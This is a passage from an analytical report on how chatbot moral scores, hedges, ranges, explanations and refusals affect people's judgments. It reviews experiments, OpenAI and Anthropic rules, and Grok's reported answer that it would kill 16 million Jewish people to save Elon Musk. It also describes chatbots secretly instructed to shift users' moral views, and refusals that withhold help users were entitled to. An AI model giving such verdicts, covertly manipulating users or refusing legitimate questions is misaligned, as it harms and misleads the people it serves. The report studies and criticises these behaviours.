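| Neither chance | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Most people preferred the engineer who was more likely to stay, whatever the format. But the minority who disagreed was twice as large when only the chance of advancing was given as a number as when only the chance of staying was. Switching everything from words to numbers made no significant difference (first two rows), so the distortion came from mixing the two formats.

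The largest shift in the main experiments was in a choice about a donation. A nationally representative sample of 602 American adults each decided which of two environmental charities would receive a real dollar. The Natural Resources Defense Council scored higher on accountability and finance (96% against 85%), and the Nature Conservancy scored higher on culture and community (93% against 88%). Participants saw the scores for one category as numbers and the scores for the other as bar graphs. The Council was chosen by 56.0% of participants when the accountability and finance scores were shown as numbers, but by only 25.9% when the culture and community scores were.

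Across the eight main experiments, changing the format typically shifted the share of participants choosing an option by 9 to 30 percentage points. For most of these experiments, Chang and colleagues also report Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The values range from about 0.25 to 0.62. The effect persisted when mistakes cost participants money. In one experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus based on that worker's results in a trivia game. Those who saw the less useful of two test scores as a number earned 6% less.

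### Why the number gets more weight

Chang and colleagues think that numbers get more weight mainly because they are easier to compare. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a new park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw numbers that, like scores out of 10, are very easy to compare (75/100 and 25/100). Others saw awkward fractions with the same values (51/68 and 23/92). With easy numbers, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the effect disappeared, and the difference reversed slightly.

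In the donation experiment, people who felt more comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, while actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. This is slightly worrying for policy work because analysts and officials who handle statistics every day presumably feel comfortable with numbers.

Precision doesn't seem to be why people favor attributes given as numbers. *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describes an experiment in which people still favored the quantified attribute when a restaurant's price was a range, $25 to $45, instead of a single figure of $35. The effect also appeared when people had only one option to consider. Among people who saw only the Luxe, 72.4% chose to book it when its rating was given as a number, and 40.2% when its price was.

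Suppose a city council is choosing between two sites for a homeless shelter and asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot scores the sites 7.9 and 6.4 for fairness, but describes in words how far each is from the clinics that residents need. If people treat moral scores like hotel ratings, the council members will give fairness more weight, and distance to the clinics less, than they would otherwise have wanted. This could happen even if both fairness scores were perfectly accurate.

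But people may not treat moral scores like hotel ratings. Chang and colleagues suggest that moral trade-offs could be an exception, because people may find it distasteful to put numbers on them and rely too much on words instead. In their experiments with parks and charities, which come fairly close to public decisions, people gave the numbers more weight than the words. Still, a score for a charity's finances is less likely to offend people than a score for the worth of a life.

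### What readers remember

Readers often learn more from round numbers than from precise ones, though precise numbers may win trust. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 1,047 people read three news stories that contained six numbers. About half saw precise figures, such as a university system admitting 28,752 of 41,282 applicants. The others saw rounded figures, such as 30,000 of 40,000. Everyone then had to recall the numbers and make estimates from them, such as the percentage admitted. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the precise value, even for readers who had seen only the rounded one.

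Rounding made the stories less accurate, but readers of the round numbers recalled 68% of the numbers approximately correctly, compared with 49% for readers of the precise ones. They also got 60% of the estimates approximately right, compared with 27%, and answered slightly faster.

Rounding would probably help far less with a moral score, since 6.8 is about as easy to remember as 7. It could help more with exchange rates such as "3,150 American lives". In a survey by the same team, about 80% of 72 people found two or three leading digits acceptable whatever the size of the number, so most readers wouldn't mind the rounding.

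Words can also mislead. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl describe earlier work by Mislavsky and Gaertig on people who received two forecasts of the same event. People more often judged the event more probable than either adviser had suggested when both advisers said "rather likely" than when both gave numbers. If the same is true of moral advice, someone who hears "rather wrong" from two chatbots may conclude "very wrong". That might be reasonable if the chatbots were independent, but different models learn from much the same text.

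### Moral advice from a chatbot

The best-known experiment on moral advice from a chatbot began two weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed these answers to Americans who had to judge one of two trolley problems, either diverting the trolley with a switch or pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". The advice included a recommendation and a short argument, but no score.

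The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority. In their follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report that 63% of people thought it was right to push the man when ChatGPT argued for it, compared with 25% when it argued against it. The gap was larger when the advice supposedly came from a moral advisor (72% against 17%), but the difference between the two gaps narrowly missed statistical significance.

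Participants did not notice how much the advice had affected them. In the 2023 experiment, 80% said that they would have made the same judgment without it, while participants estimated that only 67% of the others would have done so. But the judgments they said they would have made without the advice differed according to which advice they had read. Asking users would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a chatbot's moral score has influenced them.

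The effect on a typical reader is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could correctly say both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, and it is a reasonable way to test whether advice sways people who understood it. But people who remember advice are probably also those who took it most seriously.

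A larger Japanese study found an effect in only one of the two dilemmas. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, first asked 111 people for their judgments without any advice, a comparison that Krügel and colleagues had lacked. Of these, 50.5% approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% of pushing the man off the bridge. Another 1,814 people then each worked on one of four tasks with advice that GPT-4 had written but that was attributed either to ChatGPT or to an expert. Advice in either direction shifted judgments about pulling the switch but made no significant difference to judgments about pushing the man, where Krügel and colleagues had found the most dramatic effect.

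Ikeda suggests that people resist advice when an act arouses strong negative emotions, as pushing someone to his death does. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why advice swayed Americans on the same dilemma. The two studies used different advice, populations and ways of selecting participants, and any of these could explain the different results. Ikeda also found that the advice influenced other choices, such as whether to prefer a male surgeon with 20 years of experience to a female surgeon with 30, so the effect isn't limited to trolley dilemmas.

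### Advice without reasons

Readers might dismiss a bare score more easily than a reasoned verdict because it comes without an argument. Krügel and colleagues tested something close to this in their follow-up, which returned to the bridge dilemma. They deleted the argument from half of the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows the share of the 1,269 analyzed participants who thought it right to push the man.

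| Source and direction of the advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, for pushing | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against pushing | 18% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference in any row. ChatGPT's bare advice moved people slightly more than its reasoned advice, though this could be chance. The gap between the two directions was 54 points for bare advice and 43 for reasoned advice. With roughly 150 to 175 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from arguments but probably not a large one.

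The arguments did make ChatGPT's advice seem more plausible to the people who followed it. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 4.31 with an argument and 3.49 without. They also rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than followers of the "moral advisor" rated that advisor's. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people in a painful dilemma welcome any advice that lets them escape it, and justify the choice to themselves afterward. If so, the effect may be weaker when someone idly asks how wrong it is to eat meat, since they face no painful choice and probably already have a view.

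Other evidence suggests that reasons do matter. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how far people conformed to moral judgments from other people, from an AI that gave no reasons, and from an AI that did, with about 40 participants in each group. Conformity to the AI that gave reasons was statistically indistinguishable from conformity to humans, while conformity to the AI that gave none differed from both by about 0.8 standard deviations. The paper suggests that reasons make an AI seem unbiased and "ethically literate". The groups were much smaller than in the trolley study, and the two results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether a bare moral score influences people as much as a reasoned one or much less.

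### Moving people's own ratings

In some experiments, the people being advised gave numbers but the chatbot did not. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to make the participant's judgment stricter or more lenient. Ratings moved in the intended direction by roughly 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to about 1.0 to 2.1.

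People's moral ratings often change by a point or two within a week, but such noise should go in both directions and also appear after ordinary conversations. The four control conversations produced no change, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Oddly, the effect grew after the conversations ended, and a sample of 53 is too small to show why. Participants' views about punishment did not shift, so they may have changed how they described the acts more than what they would do about them. The persuasion was also deliberate, whereas a chatbot that gives 6.8 when asked isn't usually trying to change anyone's mind.

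*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that models built with a particular moral outlook can influence their users' moral inclinations, but it does not examine which users are most susceptible.

An AI's assessment of a person can also affect that person's later decisions. In the studies reported in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants received a fake AI assessment of their own morality, which they believed was real. They then decided which of two patients should get a kidney, and the assessment influenced their choices. The kidney choice is closer to a real allocation decision than a trolley problem is, but the assessment was about the participants' character, not the options.

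In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, 40% of a representative sample of 446 people in the UK thought it unacceptable for an AI to score people's moral traits, and 26% thought it acceptable. Slightly fewer, 35%, objected to AI scores for ordinary traits. Disapproval may not do much to protect people from an AI's influence, though. The people who followed ChatGPT's advice in the bridge dilemma did so even though they rated its moral authority fairly low.

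### The untested comparison

No published experiment appears to have given some people an AI's moral verdict as a number and others the same verdict in words. The nearest match, *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 272 people moral dilemmas in which someone either "will die" or has a stated percentage chance of dying. Those percentages describe how likely a death is, not how wrong it would be.

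There also seems to be no such test with officials, doctors or judges. Participants in the existing experiments were mostly students and online survey panelists, who had a few minutes and little at stake. Professionals may resist a bare score because they know the subject and must justify their decisions to others, but they may also welcome one because a number is easy to put in a report.

The claim that spuriously precise moral scores harm policy and ethical decisions is therefore an inference. It assumes that people treat a decimal from a chatbot as they treat one from a person, that a moral score gains extra weight as a hotel rating does, and that people follow numerical moral advice about as readily as verbal advice. All three assumptions are plausible, but the averaging program casts doubt on the first, and people's distaste for putting numbers on moral trade-offs casts doubt on the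 second. The evidence that AI advice can change moral judgments is considerably stronger than the evidence that a number makes that advice more persuasive.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give everyone the same case, randomly assign them to see the AI's verdict as "6.8 out of 10", "7 out of 10" or "fairly seriously wrong", or to see no verdict, and then compare what each group decides. If about half of one group chose an option, the researchers would need roughly 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. Recruiting that many people is easy with an online panel but very hard with judges or senior officials.

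## What deployed assistants say and what their makers ask of them

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, put a number on how many people it would sacrifice to save Musk. Landymore's *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet* quotes the chatbot's replies to users of X. In one dilemma, a switch would vaporize either Musk's brain or the world's Jewish population, about 16 million people. Grok chose to kill the 16 million, writing in a since-deleted post that this was "far below my ~50 percent global threshold (~4.1B)", the point up to which Musk's possible benefit to billions would outweigh the deaths "in utilitarian terms".

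### A threshold without a calculation

The only arithmetic in Grok's post is halving the world's population of 8.26 billion to get about 4.1 billion. The post includes no reason for choosing half. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would have to estimate how much good Musk would do if he lived and how much of it would happen without him.

The threshold is also absurd because of how much good Musk's survival would have to do to make up for killing half of humanity. If the victims would otherwise have lived another 40 years each, his survival would have to give everyone in the other half an extra 40 years of life, or do as much good for later generations. Even if Musk's work gave 4 billion people one extra week of life each, the total would equal about 1.9 million lives of 40 years, far fewer than 16 million. The calculation would also have to include whatever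 the 16 million victims would have done for other people, which the post ignored.

Grok's threshold also changed between answers. In another dilemma that Landymore quotes, a self-driving car had to hit either Musk or a million homeless people. Grok again answered in favor of saving Musk, but this time "unless the number exceeds, say, 1 billion lives". The word "say" suggests that the figure is only a rough illustration, but the two cut-offs still differ by a factor of four.

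Grok would have made the same choice with a threshold of 40%, 10% or 1%, because sixteen million people are about 0.2% of humanity. The choice depended on the assumption that Musk's future work is worth more than millions of lives, and the 50% threshold only made that assumption look like the result of a calculation.

Grok's verdict would have been just as monstrous without a number. Rounding and hedging would not have helped, because the threshold was already round, and Grok had called its figures approximate and ended by asking "What's your view?" The false exactness is a separate, lesser fault. It invites readers to argue about whether the threshold should be 50% or 40%, when they should reject the idea that Musk's life could justify the killing at all.

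Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk’s Brain* (2025) reports that, despite the headline, Grok chose to destroy Musk's brain when Gizmodo's reporters tried the dilemma themselves. Grok stuck to that choice when they added that destroying the brain would also destroy Grok. Its verdict was much better than in the earlier answer, but its number was much less accurate. Grok put the number of Jewish lives at stake at "six million (or whatever the actual current number is)". The real figure is about 16 million, and Gizmodo suspects that Grok reproduced the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

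One retest can't show how often Grok gives each answer. If it chose to save Musk half the time, a single retest would contradict the first answer half the time, even if xAI had changed nothing. The reporters also asked Grok which American states have no R in their names. It listed 12 in one conversation and 10 in another, and the correct number is 29. Readers can check that answer against a map, but they have no similar way to check how many people it is right to kill to save Musk.

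Grok had favored Musk before. According to Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk*, it had called him "the single greatest person in modern history" a month earlier and rated him more athletic than LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning users had tried to provoke such answers. That may explain how extreme the answers were, but not why they all favored the company's owner, which is bias rather than false precision.

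### OpenAI's rules on numbers

OpenAI publishes a set of rules for its models, the Model Spec. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to use percentages or confidence intervals only if a user or developer explicitly asked for them. When models were unsure of a quantity, they were to give a round number with a word such as "about", or a range where appropriate.

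One example is the number of species of megafauna, or very large animals, that went extinct in the last ice age. OpenAI approves of the answers "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects 127. Since 127 lies inside the approved range, the objection must be that nobody knows the number that exactly.

OpenAI doesn't follow this rule consistently. In a nearby example about the population of Paraguay, the approved answer is "approximately 6,972,807", which the model has found on the web. The rejected answer is 6,109,644, from the 2022 census. OpenAI rejects it because it is probably out of date, not because it is too precise. "About 7 million" would have been better, because the two sources differ by more than 860,000 people, which makes the last digits of either worthless. The approved answer does name its source and date, so a reader can check where the digits came from, whereas a chatbot's 6.8 for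 eating meat has no such source.

These rules mainly restrict numbers that nobody requested. A model could still give a number to a user who asks for a score from 0 to 10, though the rule on rounding would favor "about 7" over 6.8. A rule against volunteering numbers also would not have prevented a reply that Landymore reports, in which a user asked Grok for an "upper limit" on how many people it would sacrifice and Grok answered with about 50% of the world's population.

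Rounding to a range also works better for a count of extinct species than for a rating of wrongness. There is a true number of extinct species, and a range of 100 to 150 either contains it or doesn't. If a model rates the wrongness of eating meat as "5 to 8", it is much less clear what would make that range correct.

### Neutral on euthanasia, blunt about genocide

The Model Spec of October 2025 also covers whether a model should give a moral verdict at all. On questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI told models to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance.

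In the OpenAI example closest to the meat question, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer describes the advantages of each. OpenAI rejects an answer that favors adoption on ethical grounds, partly because its "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder. By the same standard, someone who asks how wrong it is to eat meat should get the main considerations and no score.

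Users could override this default by explicitly asking for a particular viewpoint. But if a user only insists that the model will "HAVE to pick a side", OpenAI's approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and answer "YES". This avoids spurious precision, because a coin flip is clearly not a measurement, but it is useless as moral advice.

When a model gives an opinion, OpenAI wanted it to present the opinion as subjective instead of uncertain. Under this rule, a model could say "In my view it's fairly wrong" but not "I'm 70% sure it's wrong." That makes sense if moral opinions are like tastes, because people are rarely unsure what they like. It fits badly with MacAskill and colleagues' approach, in which someone can be 70% sure of a moral claim.

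The Spec also suggests that, on subjective questions, models could state their interpretation and assumptions and explain their reasons. If a user insists on a score, this advice comes close to recommending a qualified one, such as a separate figure for each moral standard. But none of the Spec's examples of moral questions includes a score.

OpenAI asked its models to answer straightforward questions directly, for example by saying clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Grok's verdict would break this rule whatever threshold Grok cited. In another example, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person (refer to them as the wrong gender) to stop a nuclear war, and demands only "Yes" or "No". The approved answer is "Yes", and either answering "No" or calling the question complex is a violation.

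The example is useful for catching a model that hedges on everything, but it is an easy case because nearly every moral view leads to "Yes". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, makes a similar complaint about a later version of the rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he writes that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Examples about genocide and nuclear war do little to help a model decide whether a question about factory farming is contested or has a clear answer.

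OpenAI also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model can use this ranking to decide when to hedge or say nothing on a factual question. But if a model answers a contested moral question with "6.8", the ranking can't show whether that is better or worse than no answer, because nobody can show whether 6.8 is right.

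OpenAI did not want its models to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, and argued that refusing to discuss a polarizing one "implicitly endorses the status quo". A vegan could make the same argument against neutrality, since most people eat meat and will presumably keep doing so if their chatbot only lists considerations. OpenAI acknowledged that neutrality may be controversial for this reason, but said that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

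OpenAI's rules gave developers, who build products on its models, more authority than the users of those products. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and a user who asks what it believes gets a firm "No". OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. A developer could similarly tell a model to answer every moral question with only a number. Fourie and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini for bare wrongness scores, and by giving them the model did roughly what OpenAI's rules required.

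### The rewrite of October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update mainly added rules for teenage users. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both August changes could matter for moral scores, because a request to rate wrongness from 0 to 10 presupposes that wrongness fits such a scale, and a model that is clear about its limits might say that it cannot measure wrongness.

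A much larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the new version's core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

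OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style but kept the rule on objectivity, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as one of the stronger defaults. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user would like to hear it. A model that gives a judge and a debt collector different scores for breaking the law, as GPT-4.1 mini did, would probably violate this rule unless they had asked for different perspectives.

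Another new section, on considering context, may have the opposite effect. It explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants. For example, a year of requests for vegan recipes gives ChatGPT plenty of evidence about a user's diet. The model should presumably use that evidence when it suggests dinner but ignore it when it rates how wrong it is to eat meat.

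Constantin and Newsroom America don't mention the rules on rounding and percentages. In the old version, those rules were under "Seek the truth together" rather than with the style rules, so the cuts to the style rules may not have affected them. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in detail and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

The rules describe how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, but the company acknowledged in both 2025 and 2026 that its models did not yet fully follow them. OpenAI also adjusts how its models hedge without changing the rules. According to the release notes for March 3, 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". After that update, ChatGPT may have stopped attaching warnings to some moral scores.

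The models themselves also change quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although developers could still use it then. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is therefore not a fact about today's ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's permission to decline

In *System Prompts*, Anthropic publishes the instructions that its website and apps give its chatbot, Claude, at the start of every conversation. The instructions of April 16, 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 let Claude decline when someone asks for a yes or no "or any other short or single word response" on a complex or contested issue. Claude can instead give a nuanced answer and explain why a short one wouldn't be appropriate.

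That passage doesn't mention numerical scores, but a bare 6.8 is clearly a short response. The instruction allows Claude to decline but doesn't require it to, so answering 6.8 would also comply. The passage doesn't specify what Claude should include with a score, such as a range or a moral standard.

The permission covers only complex or contested issues, which are still difficult to tell from plain ones. If Claude treated the question about misgendering and nuclear war as contested, it could decline to answer yes or no and explain the nuances. OpenAI gives a reply much like that as an example of a violation. Anthropic's wording is better suited to preventing glib answers to hard questions, and OpenAI's example to preventing evasive answers to easy ones.

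Anthropic does restrict numbers about diet and exercise when a user shows signs of disordered eating. Claude should not give that user specific numbers or targets, because they could encourage the disorder. The numbers might be accurate, so the rule is based only on their effect on the reader. Someone could defend a restriction on moral scores the same way, but the evidence that such scores harm readers is much weaker.

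These instructions don't apply when a developer connects to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. A hospital building an advice tool on Claude would have to write its own rule about contested questions. Researchers usually test models through such interfaces too, so the moral scores they collect may differ from what Claude would tell someone using the app. But the difference may be small if Claude's training already makes it cautious about short verdicts.

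### Scores for acts and scores for people

The US government has a contract with xAI for Grok, according to Gizmodo. The contract doesn't show that any official has relied on a moral score from Grok, since officials might be using it only to summarize documents.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI to evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to harmful treatment in a context unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

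The ban covers ratings of people, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that rates the act of eating meat at 6.8. It could apply if a car insurer used AI to rate its customers' morals from a year of their grocery purchases and charged people with low scores more. It wouldn't matter whether the system gave a customer 3.2 out of 10, a rounded 3 or the label "untrustworthy", because the law covers classifications as well as numerical scores.

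## Tests of refusals, hedges, ranges and conditional scores

OpenAI has told its models to hedge in everyday words, and Anthropic lets Claude decline to give a short verdict on a contested issue. Whether either policy helps depends on how people react to hedges and refusals. Researchers have tested both on hundreds of people, and have also tested ranges and explanations. The experiments concern facts, such as medical questions and immigration figures, so that researchers can check the answers. These experiments are decent evidence of how readers react to each kind of answer, but weaker evidence of which kind suits a moral score.

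### Hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong.

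| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%).

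Random hedges helped because the AI was wrong so often. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better system, random hedges would lower their overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%.

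Hedges on facts also work partly by prompting people to check the answer. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Someone who gets a hedged score for the wrongness of eating meat can read more arguments but can't look up the right score.

Readers can also misunderstand why an AI hedges. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI could not answer that particular question, and only ten mentioned that the question itself was hard. First-person hedges made people more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). On a contested moral question, "I'm not sure, but I'd say 6.8" wrongly suggests that a better model would know the score. "People disagree about this" is more accurate, although an impersonal phrase may do less to make readers cautious.

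A hedge should be more useful if it appears only when a model has reason to doubt its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with three older models, including GPT-3.5. They asked 301 people to read the models' explanations of their answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates, based on the models' ordinary explanations, were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

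In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were considerably better at judging how reliable the answers were than readers of ordinary explanations had been.

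But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could use any source they liked, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy. A person given a well-hedged moral score is probably more like the people in the exam experiment.

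Nobody can check a model's confidence on contested moral questions, so a developer could instead match the wording of its hedges to how divided people are in surveys. The hedges would then accurately reflect public opinion, and the model's output would have to label them as describing opinion.

### Ranges

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied whether people trust a number less when its source admits uncertainty about it. They ran four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with short news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, 5,780 people took part.

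Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of the drop in trust came from uncertainty expressed in words. Calling a figure an estimate and giving its range worked best.

This is good news for a statistics office that worries about publishing its margins of error. It is less clearly good for moral scores, because keeping readers' trust is desirable only if the number is reliable. A chatbot that answers "68, with a range of 64 to 72" copies the form of a statistical estimate, and readers may trust it as they would an official immigration figure. A vague phrase could serve them better by making them trust the 68 less.

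A moral score can also have several different ranges. Suppose a model's scores for a policy's fairness vary from 64 to 72 when someone repeats the question, most people surveyed give scores from 30 to 90, and the policy scores 40 on one moral standard and 85 on another. All three ranges are accurate, but a reader who sees only "64 to 72" might well conclude that the matter is nearly settled. A range therefore needs a label showing what varies. Even labeled ranges across standards can hide the fact that one option is worse than another on every standard, as with the ranges for meat and leather.

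### Explanations

Asking a chatbot to justify its score seems like an obvious safeguard, but an explanation can make a bad answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were mostly too hard for them. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Five groups of about 25 people saw different material alongside the answers:

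| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |

One-sided explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while two-sided explanations made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

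Their figures don't quite support that. With the full reasoning text or the two-sided arguments, people accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 16 points with one-sided arguments and only 6 with no explanation. By this measure every kind of explanation helped, and the reasoning text helped as much as the two-sided arguments. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be chance.

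*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), a larger experiment with 308 people, gives firmer support for the worry. It reports that explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A source can support a factual input to a moral score, such as how many people a policy would leave on the street, but not the score itself.

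People are also poor judges of where an answer came from. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts, but for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterward. A chatbot that defends a fairness score of 68 could likewise give a convincing reason that had no part in producing the score.

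The danger may be smaller on moral questions, since Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice about the bridge dilemma was no more persuasive with an argument than without one. Two-sided arguments still seem safer for a contested question, because they at least give the reader grounds for rejecting the score.

### Refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 Americans to rate 18 AI replies to factual questions. Some answers were right and others deliberately false. For most groups, two or four of the replies were refusals. Each refusal was either the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" alone or the same sentence with a short reason, for example that the system had found conflicting information.

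People were most satisfied with right answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the right ones. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 for people who saw two refusals, but made no significant difference for people who saw four. A chatbot that refused to score any moral question, and explained why each time, would soon lose most of the benefit of explaining.

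Nahar and colleagues found no sign that occasional refusals made a system's other answers seem more careful. Refusals lowered overall opinion of the system only among people who strongly dislike uncertainty. Those people were also worse at telling right answers from false ones, so a company that dropped refusals to please them would remove a protection from the users who most need it.

Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on user ratings may teach them to guess. Such training would also favor a confident score of 6.8 over a refusal.

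The experiment left out polarizing subjects such as politics and religion, so it doesn't show how people react when a chatbot won't take a moral position. Nahar and colleagues cite Pasch's earlier finding that users substantially penalized refusals on ethical grounds. But a chatbot that refuses on those grounds implies that the request is improper, which may annoy people more than hearing that a question is contested.

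Users' annoyance is a weak argument against refusing, because users also preferred false answers to refusals. A stronger objection is that refusing withholds help the model could give. Even if a model can't measure how unfair a policy is, it may be able to identify an alternative that does better on every standard the user cares about. A refusal can also create false balance. A chatbot's refusal to compare a lottery for shelter beds with a policy of turning away people of one religion implies that the two are equally defensible.

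A refusal may also send the user to a less careful source, such as a chatbot that will give a number for any moral question. The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 on a 5-point scale. A refusal is presumably more frustrating than a hedge. But the stable overall ratings in the refusal experiment suggest that a few refusals would not drive most people away.

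### One request, four replies

An invented request shows how the alternatives differ. A city has 100 shelter beds and 200 people who need one, half of them at high medical risk. An official asks a chatbot to score three policies for fairness out of 100:

- *Risk first*: the beds go to the 100 people at high risk.
- *Lottery*: everyone has the same chance.
- *Queue*: the shelter admits people in the order they arrive, as it does now. Sick people find it hard to queue, so an estimated 40 beds go to people at high risk and 60 to others.

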